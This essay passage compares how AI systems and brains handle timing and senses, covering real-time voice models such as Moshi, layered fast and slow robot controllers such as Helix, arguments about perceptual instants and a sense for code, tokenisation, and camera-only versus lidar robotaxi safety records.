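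These agents were tiny, and no people have played the same game, so the comparison with humans is indirect. But the agents learned to time what the task required without acquiring the human pattern of errors. The game may have made this easier by giving them exactly one observation per step, which served as a perfectly regular clock. A brain has to keep time with noisy cells, and an emulation would include those cells, so it should make the original person's timing errors.

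### Listening and talking at the same time

A voice assistant has to keep pace with the people talking to it. Early assistants converted speech to text, passed the text to a language model and converted the answer back to speech, which delayed replies by several seconds. They also waited for the user to finish speaking, whereas people in conversation talk over each other 10 to 20% of the time.

Moshi (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) was the first language model to hold a spoken conversation in real time while listening and speaking at once, which is called full-duplex. It divides time into frames of 80 milliseconds (ms), or 12.5 a second. In every frame, it takes in a small set of tokens representing the user's sound and produces another set for its own voice. It often predicts a piece of text just before the matching sound, which makes its speech more coherent. When it isn't speaking,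 it produces silence. Its delay is at least two frames, or 160 ms, and about 200 ms in practice, similar to the gap between human speakers.

The frame length is also the time limit for processing each frame. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), which describes a voice system with the same 80 ms frames, explains that if processing takes longer than this, frames queue up and the delay grows without limit. A model that needed 90 ms per frame would be 7.5 seconds behind after a minute of speech.

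Moshi usually finishes processing each frame well before the next one is due. *Context Spanning* (2026) measured about 35 ms of processing per frame. The paper's proposed method gives Moshi information from a larger model during a conversation, and Moshi has to process it within the duration of a single frame. A 256-frame passage raised the processing time to 62 ms, which still fits, but a 600-frame passage raised it to 86 ms, which is too long.

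By 2026, larger companies had adopted the full-duplex approach. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced a voice model that chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It replaced a system that waited for silence before replying and could treat a pause for thought as the end of a sentence. GPT‑Live keeps processing throughout a call, even when nobody is talking. OpenAI released it to outside developers in September (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

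GPT-Live handles the conversation but passes harder questions to a more capable model, initially GPT-5.5. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that audio travels on its own fast path, so a slow web search doesn't delay the conversation. A long call eventually exceeds the model's memory limit, and compressing the record takes time. The system therefore prepares a second copy of the model with the compressed record while the first keeps talking, then switches to the second. By contrast, the sleep-like language models described earlier have to stop taking in text while they consolidate it. Dolphins avoid a similar interruption by sleeping with half of the brain at a time.

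Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes a rival system that handles video as well as sound. It repeatedly takes in 200 ms of input and then generates 200 ms of output. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that such a model alternates between listening and speaking rather than doing both at once. It switches so quickly that the conversation seems continuous.

In tests by Thinking Machines, the company's own model replied after 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 1.18 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 on its fastest setting and 1.63 seconds on its most thorough setting. On a set of spoken reasoning questions, the Thinking Machines model scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% when it could consult a slower model in the background. The company has larger models, but they are still too slow for live conversation.

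Other designs let the rate vary. *AdaptDuplex* (2026) describes a voice model that chooses among several window lengths as the conversation changes. People's timing sets rough limits on frame length for all these systems, but evidently no single length within those limits is correct.

### Robots with fast and slow networks

A robot has to react in time to falling objects as well as to people. Figure's *Helix* describes a 2025 model that controls the whole upper body of a humanoid robot, including its individual fingers. Helix has two networks. The larger one, with about 7 billion parameters, interprets camera images and instructions 7 to 9 times a second. It compresses what the robot should do into a summary and sends this to the smaller network, which has about 80 million parameters and updates the robot's movements 200 times a second. The smaller network can combine a summary that is a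 tenth of a second old with a newer view of the robot's hands.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the 2026 successor, which also controls the legs and adds touch sensors and palm cameras. A third network, System 0, handles balance and whole-body movement. According to Alex Knowledge Base's *Introducing Helix 02*, which summarises Figure's technical account, this network has only 10 million parameters and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. It receives its targets from System 1, which still runs at 200 updates a second. System 2 sits above both and handles language, goals and the order of tasks.

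| System | Time between updates | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Text chatbot | No fixed interval | When the user sends a message |
| Thinking Machines' voice model | 200 ms | Conversation |
| Helix, larger network | 110 to 140 ms | Changes in the scene, and the network's own size |
| Moshi | 80 ms | Conversation |
| Helix, smaller network | 5 ms | Moving hands and objects |
| Helix 02, System 0 | 1 ms | Balance and contact with the ground |

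A rough calculation shows that Helix's larger network, which typically updates every 125 ms, is too slow to keep a robot balanced. A standing robot whose weight is centred a metre above the floor behaves like an upside-down pendulum. As it topples, its tilt grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.32 seconds. The tilt would therefore grow by nearly half in 125 ms, but by less than 2% in 5 ms. A hard foot striking a hard floor requires even faster control, because the force can build up within a few milliseconds.

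### Reflexes by imitation or necessity

Helix's pairing of a fast system with a slower one loosely resembles how people control their movements. When someone trips, their body starts to correct itself before they have thought about it, and they can plan a route across the room without attending to each muscle. Figure's names encourage the comparison, since the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised "System 1" for quick intuition and "System 2" for slow, deliberate thought. But Helix's System 1 moves fingers rather than making snap judgements, and its System 2 updates several times a second, while a person may deliberate for days.

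Some of the likeness comes from imitation. Figure trained System 0 on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, and then by trial and error in simulation, so one would expect the robot to move somewhat like a person. But the recordings do not explain why Figure divided the work between fast and slow networks. GPT-Live and the Thinking Machines system make a similar division, and neither has limbs to control. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* pairs a model that reasons about physical spaces with another that produces movements. Engineers were nesting fast control loops inside slower ones long before neural networks controlled robots. In an electric motor drive, for example, a fast loop adjusts the current while a slower one adjusts the speed.

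Brains and machines share the more basic problem that good decisions take time but some events require a fast response. In an animal, part of the delay comes from sending signals along nerves, so it helps to have circuits close to the muscles, like the local loops in the fly's nerve cord. In a robot, signals cross the body almost instantly, but a network with billions of parameters takes a long time to run. Both therefore leave urgent tasks to small, fast circuits or networks. On this explanation, engineers will merge the networks if hardware becomes fast enough to run the largest one at every step, whereas they would have no reason to if the division were essential to intelligence.

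The rates differ from human ones, which is further evidence against imitation. The fastest human stretch reflexes take around 30 ms, long enough for System 0 to send 30 commands. People can manage with slower reflexes partly because their springy muscles and tendons absorb some of the shock of a step before any signal reaches the spinal cord. A robot with stiff joints needs faster control to compensate. An emulated person controlling such a robot might therefore need a fast controller that the human nervous system lacks.

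### A stretch of time treated as now

Some researchers think general intelligence needs something closer to human timing. In *Perceptual time, perceptual reality, and general intelligence*, the computer scientist Leslie Smith argues that people gather events into "perceptual instants", short stretches that each count as now, rather than perceiving the world as a series of points in time. He describes one kind lasting about 30 to 50 ms, within which the brain combines sight, sound and the other senses. A longer kind lasts about three seconds and corresponds more closely to what people consciously experience as the present.

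His evidence for the short instant includes the fact that clicks fuse into a tone at about 18 a second and similar pictures fuse into movement at about 20 a second. The physical world may also favour this timescale. If someone hammers a nail ten metres away, the sound arrives about 30 ms after the sight, and a brain that combined signals over a shorter period would perceive the two as separate events.

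Smith would build an AGI from parallel processes, one or more for each sense, and combine their results every 30 to 50 ms. A short-term store would hold roughly the last three seconds and treat everything in that period about equally, instead of letting each event fade from the moment it happens. The machine would act on three levels: reactions within the 30 to 50 ms interval, immediate actions within the three-second one, and slow planning. Smith believes a body is critical for AGI but says he cannot prove it. He also accepts that the shorter interval could matter in people but not in machines.

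The evidence supports the three levels of action, since Helix 02 also has three, though it runs them at quite different speeds. There is less support for the specific time windows. Moshi's frames are about twice as long as Smith's short instant, and the Thinking Machines model works in slices at least four times as long as that instant, yet both can hold a conversation. System 0's steps are at least 30 times shorter than the instant. None of these designs relies on a three-second present either. Moshi can use about four minutes of conversation, and transformer attention lets it give more weight to a word from two minutes ago than to one it has just heard.

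These systems all still treat some stretch of time as a unit and differ only in its length, as a defender of Smith could point out. But the same is true of any digital system that samples the world at intervals, so we can learn little about intelligence from it. A frame also differs somewhat from a perceptual instant, because it determines when the model computes, and events inside it need not seem simultaneous. Moshi's tokens for each 80 ms frame have to capture how the sound changes within it, or the model could not reproduce speech clearly.

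Smith anticipated part of this. He says several times that the right timescales might be different in another environment, particularly a virtual one, and he limits his conclusion to an AGI that operates in a real environment. Within that limit, he is right to make the weaker claim that a machine working among people and moving objects must combine its inputs over periods that suit those surroundings. That claim does not imply that a machine needs a perceptual instant to prove theorems. The systems that proved theorems in 2026 worked through text and had no outside events to keep up with.

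Smith also notes that a computer has a complete state at each moment, which someone could copy and restart, while a brain's activity is spread over time, with no obvious way to take a snapshot. He thinks a computer could probably still reproduce perceptual time. An emulation could do this by storing signals still travelling between neurons, as the fly models do with their 1.8 ms delays. If people have perceptual instants, a faithful emulation would need them too, measured in its own subjective time.

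### The case for higher frequencies

In *Ultra Instinct*, written in 2025 for the robot maker 1X, Eric Jang called for faster machines but did not require a particular update rate. He compared the speeds of decisions to the spectrum of light, of which people see only a narrow band. Trees respond to their surroundings too slowly for people to notice, and hummingbirds adjust their wings too quickly. Chatbots at the time took about half a second to start a reply, so he described them as intelligence at 1 to 2 hertz. He estimated that people take turns in conversation at 5 to 10 hertz, and decide where to look and where to put their hands and feet at about 10 hertz.

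A home robot that reacted within 100 ms could open a door as someone approached, or stop talking when it saw that they wanted to interrupt. Jang predicted that by late 2027, any AI that could not act well at rates from 0.1 to 10 hertz would seem "incomplete". He had a vested interest in this forecast, because 1X sells humanoid robots and the essay ends by inviting readers to join his team.

His figures mix up the delay before a response with the number of updates per second. Moshi updates 12.5 times a second but takes about 200 ms to respond. A satellite video call can show 30 frames a second and still be frustrating because of the delay. Similarly, a higher frame rate would not much help a robot that opened the door too late.

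Voice products have moved in the direction Jang wanted, and some tasks seem to require this change. Thinking Machines asked models to watch a video and count someone's exercises aloud. Existing commercial models stayed silent or answered wrongly because they respond when a user speaks, not when something happens on screen. Better reasoning would not fix this in a live session. The same models might do much better with a recording, but a person exercising needs the count during the set.

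Faster models can be less accurate, however. On a test of following instructions in spoken conversation, the Thinking Machines model scored 43.4%, while GPT-realtime-2.0 scored 48.5% on its most thorough setting but took four times as long to reply. A machine that only reviewed contracts would gain nothing from reacting in a tenth of a second, and the speed tests in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI would not require it to catch a falling cup.

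Jang also thinks machines will have to discard information much more effectively. He cites estimates that human senses take in about a billion bits a second, while people consciously perceive only about ten. Ten bits a second equals one token a second from a vocabulary of 1,024, and no system he knew of could compress a robot's sensor data that far in real time. Training is easier because recordings can be played at any speed. Jang suggests slowing down videos of quick movements and speeding up videos of growing plants, so a model could learn from behaviour that people watching at normal speed would miss.

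## Machines with senses that people lack

A robot that learns from slowed-down video still sees roughly what a person would see. Designers can also give machines senses that people lack, such as measuring distance by laser. People have argued for decades over whether such senses would help machines with programming and driving.

### A sense for program code

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested giving a young AI a sensory modality for billiard balls, for a large Go board or, most ambitiously, for program code. He divided a mind into five levels, each built on the one below: code or neurons, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts, and deliberation. He thought early AI had failed partly because researchers skipped the sensory level and gave their programs bare symbols, but he saw no need to copy human senses.

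Yudkowsky used "modality" to mean a stack of feature detectors. In human vision, early layers pick out contrasts and edges, and later ones use these to find surfaces and whole objects. He also wanted the layers to work in reverse, so that a mind could imagine an object by sending instructions from the high-level features to the low-level ones.

He thought these layers mainly served to recognise the same thing when its appearance changes, and he used colour vision as his example. Natural surfaces differ in how they reflect light along about five to seven dimensions, so the three kinds of colour receptor in the human eye cannot distinguish them all. But natural daylight varies along only three dimensions, so three kinds of receptor are just enough to correct for the lighting, and a tomato looks red both at noon and at sunset.

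His test for code was the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. One program can find a number in the sequence by calling itself to work out the two before it, while another loops forward from the start. The two programs look different but give the same answers. A mind with the right modality would perceive them as one thing seen from two angles, just as people see a tilted chess pawn as the same pawn.

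To find the fortieth number, however, the simplest self-calling program makes over 300 million calls, whereas the loop takes about 40 steps. A sense that hid this difference would be a poor one for a programmer. *Sensory modality for code*, a blog post that tries to work out the proposal in detail, suggests replacing groups of instructions with labelled boxes, then grouping the boxes, but leaves unsolved the related problem of how a program would label what each box does.

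In a mailing-list message, *What is a codic cortex?* (2000), Yudkowsky explained what he thought human programmers were missing. A person reads a program line by line and builds an argument about what the whole will do. Unless the program is very small, they lose track and start analysing their idea of the code instead of the code itself. An AI with a code modality would see as much of the program at once as its working memory could hold. If the program forgot to check for a null pointer (a reference to nothing, which can cause a crash), the omission would be obvious immediately. He suggested that the modality could test each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones.

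In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky took the fragility of human-written software as a sign that people handle code awkwardly. He predicted that a mind with a sense for code might outdo human programmers even if it had only "relatively primitive general intelligence".

### How language models read programs

Language models now write most of the code at leading AI laboratories, although engineers never gave them a code modality, a special sense for code. The models receive a program as tokens, just as they receive a poem or an email. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's prediction, because they may have developed something like a code modality in training. Transformer attention also lets a model use at once every part of a program that fits in its context window, which is close to what he wanted.

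Read strictly, his paper would exclude learned features from the modality level, which he mostly reserved for what programmers specify in advance. That seems too strict, because image-recognition networks learn edge detectors that do the job he described. A more useful question is whether a model's features track what a program does.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features related to correct code in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into simpler features. Just before the model started to write a program, one feature tended to be stronger if the program was going to fail. The signal was weak. Comparing the feature's strength before a failing program and before a working one would identify the failing one about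 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tahimic and Cheng call their error detector reliable because it had an F1 score of 0.82. This score combines the share of failures that the detector caught with the share of its warnings that were right. The detector flagged almost every program, so it caught 98.5% of the failures, but 30% of its warnings were false. The paper's figures imply that between 59% and 71% of the programs failed, so flagging every program would have scored between 0.74 and 0.83.

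Changing the model's features had a clearer effect. Removing a feature associated with correct code broke 84% of the programs that had worked, compared with 19% for an unrelated feature. The model often still wrote sensible comments but no usable code. But strengthening the feature fixed only 4% of the faulty programs and broke 15% of the good ones. It also made the model favour spaces, tabs and comments, so the feature may help the model produce code at all but carry little information about whether the code is right.

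The researchers measured the model before it had written anything, so the results concern what it anticipated, not how it perceives finished code. Gemma-2-2b is also far weaker than the models laboratories use for programming, and those models may have much richer features.

*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) tested something closer to the Fibonacci example. It examined four models that convert programs into lists of numbers for tasks such as finding duplicates. All four did worse when the researchers rewrote a program without changing its behavior. The problem shrank when the researchers trained the models to treat several versions of a program as the same. So these models lacked some of the constancy that Yudkowsky wanted, but they could learn more of it.

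*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) describes a harder set of examples. For each pair of programs, a solver proves that both always give the same outputs for the same inputs. The original programs have about 92 parts on average, and it takes about 53 edits to turn one program in a pair into the other. A language model could recognise such a pair by working through both programs step by step, but Yudkowsky would call that deliberation, since a programmer without any special sense can do it too.

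A measure in *Lost in the Latent Space* (2026) leaves no time for deliberation. It gives a program x and its rewritten version x′ to a model f, which turns each into a list of numbers, and calculates

shift = (1 − cos(f(x), f(x′))) × 100

where cos is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. A shift of zero would mean that the model represents both versions in essentially the same way. The model would also have to keep programs that do different things apart, or it could pass by treating all code alike.

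The evidence so far shows that models learn internal features that matter for writing code, but not that these features form a full modality. Some of the models' skill may come from external tools. A coding agent can run a program, read the error message and try again. This resembles Yudkowsky's idea of trying out each line, but a person could use the same tools.

### What tokens hide

If a language model has a sense for text, its tokeniser works like a retina, because everything the model reads passes through it. One widely used tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives a number for each piece. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the piece contains two r's, which is why language models often miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

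Someone who hears the word spoken doesn't perceive its letters either, so they can count the r's only if they know how to spell it. A model can likewise learn spellings from its training text. It can then write the word out one letter at a time, so that each letter becomes a separate token, and count the r's. Tokens therefore limit what a model can perceive directly more than what it can work out.

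A different choice of tokens can make some features of text easier for a model to perceive. In the programming language Python, the number of spaces at the start of a line affects what the program does. Some tokenisers turn a run of spaces into a single token, so the model does not have to count them. Engineers can change this kind of sense whenever they train a new model, whereas the human eye took many millions of years to evolve.

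### The case for driving by sight

In driving, the dispute is about which physical sensors a machine should have. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has long argued that a driverless car needs only cameras because people drive by sight. Engineers designed roads for human eyes, with painted lanes, coloured lights and written signs. Cameras are cheap, a car can carry enough of them to see in every direction at once, and software that uses only cameras never has to resolve conflicts between camera and laser readings.

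Most other developers of driverless cars, including Waymo, add lidar and radar. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. The distance to an object is

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time that the pulse takes to go there and back. For an object 30 metres away, t is a fifth of a millionth of a second. Radar does the same with radio waves, and can also measure speed from the change in their frequency. If a car approaches at 10 metres a second, the echo of a typical 77-gigahertz car radar returns about 5,000 hertz higher.

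| Sensor | What it does well | Where it has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, writing, brake lights, fine detail | Darkness, glare, fog and dirt; software has to infer distance |
| Lidar | Precise distances and shapes, by day or night | Fog, heavy rain and snow; cannot read the colour of a traffic light |
| Radar | Distance and speed, even in darkness or fog | Coarse detail; a stationary car can be hard to separate from its background |

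These weaknesses differ, which is the main reason to combine sensors. If low sun blinds a camera, a lidar can still detect a pedestrian. Lidar used to be far too expensive for an ordinary car, but many Chinese electric cars now include it.

Musk's argument is sound but limited. Human drivers prove that sight, with a little help from hearing and balance, is enough to drive about as safely as people do. But they also have a human brain to interpret what they see, and a car's software may need better information to do equally well. People also crash, often because they did not see something in time. A sense can be sufficient for a task without being the best one for it, or even necessary. Blind programmers, for example, write code by listening to software that reads it aloud.

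### Comparing crash records

Waymo has published much more safety data on its driverless cars than Tesla has. Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. Waymo based the human figures on police records from the same cities, left out freeways, and allowed for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. It also adjusted for which parts of each city its cars use most.

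| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| **All five** | **0.67** | **3.77** | **82%** |

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people must report to the police. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's newer figures for Austin are much better, but they cover a later period and count only crashes with injuries.

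Tesla's robotaxis are the best test of driving with cameras alone, but their record is short. In July 2026 the company claimed 380,000 miles without a human supervisor in the car and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). But Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, counted 24 driverless crashes in reports to the US road safety regulator. These happened over nearly two million miles through September, or about one every 80,000 miles. Nine were in August, and at least one of the 24 put someone in hospital.

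Earlier, when Tesla employees still rode in its robotaxis as safety monitors, Fortune (2026) calculated that the cars crashed once every 57,000 miles, compared with once every 500,000 for the average American driver. That comparison is too harsh on Tesla because driverless-car companies must report even slight contact if it allegedly causes damage, while the regulator estimates that police never hear about 60% of ordinary crashes that damage only property. The total also includes crashes that no sensor on the Tesla could have prevented, such as two described in EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026), in which another driver caused a collision with a stationary Tesla.

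Reports on the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, need to be read with similar care. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight crashes in its first two months of service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened on driverless trips at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour. The two crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds, during trials with a test driver.

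Comparing the companies by injury crashes would be fairer, but Tesla's cars have driven too few miles. At Waymo's average rate, two million miles would produce only one or two injury crashes, so one more or one fewer would greatly change the result.

More miles would make the comparison more precise, but it still could not show how much lidar and radar contribute, because the companies also differ in their software, the streets they drive on and how they rely on people. Waymo's figures come only from city roads that it had mapped in advance, a limitation analysts have raised, according to Quartz (2026). Motorhead found that in three Tesla crashes since January, a person was driving the car remotely, usually because it had stopped or could not continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, described a person driving remotely.

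Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the setting. It is much larger in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, mostly because the benchmark crash rate for human drivers is almost three times as high in San Francisco. Waymo's cars have broadly similar crash rates in both cities. To isolate the effect of the sensors, a company would have to train two versions of the same driving system, one with lidar and radar and one without, and test both on the same roads.

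Waymo's record is strong evidence that a machine with senses people lack can drive much more safely than people do on the roads it uses. It does not rule out a camera-only car that is just as safe. But lidar has become cheaper, so developers have less reason to accept the limits of human sight in the meantime.

### Adding a sense to a copied brain

A designed system can have an input for lidar from the start and learn to use it in training. An emulation has no pathway for lidar because the original brain had none, so its builders would have to send the signals through pathways that evolved for something else, such as sight or touch. Cortex can adapt to unfamiliar input, as the rewired ferrets showed, but the new signals would still compete with the old ones for the same circuits.

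An emulated person's colour vision, for example, starts from three kinds of receptor. Builders could add a virtual infrared camera and make warm objects look red, but then the person could not tell a warm object from one that is simply red. A designed system could keep infrared as a fourth channel. It could also have seven channels for visible light, enough to distinguish surfaces that look identical to people.

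An emulated programmer would likewise have no special sense for code and would have to read it by sight. Yudkowsky noted that the chess champion Garry Kasparov had no special cortex for chess and formed his ideas about the board from what his visual cortex gave him. Human programmers already get some help from editors that show different parts of a program in different colours, detect likely null-pointer errors and underline them in red. An emulation could use the same tools, and a faster one could read the results sooner, but the results would still have to fit into its field of view.

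Builders could instead connect new artificial neurons directly to the emulated brain. The brain might learn to use them well, and might even come to experience the new sense as something other than sight or touch. But the scan would not show where to attach them or how strong to make their signals, and the more the brain reorganised itself around them, the less it would resemble the person it copied.
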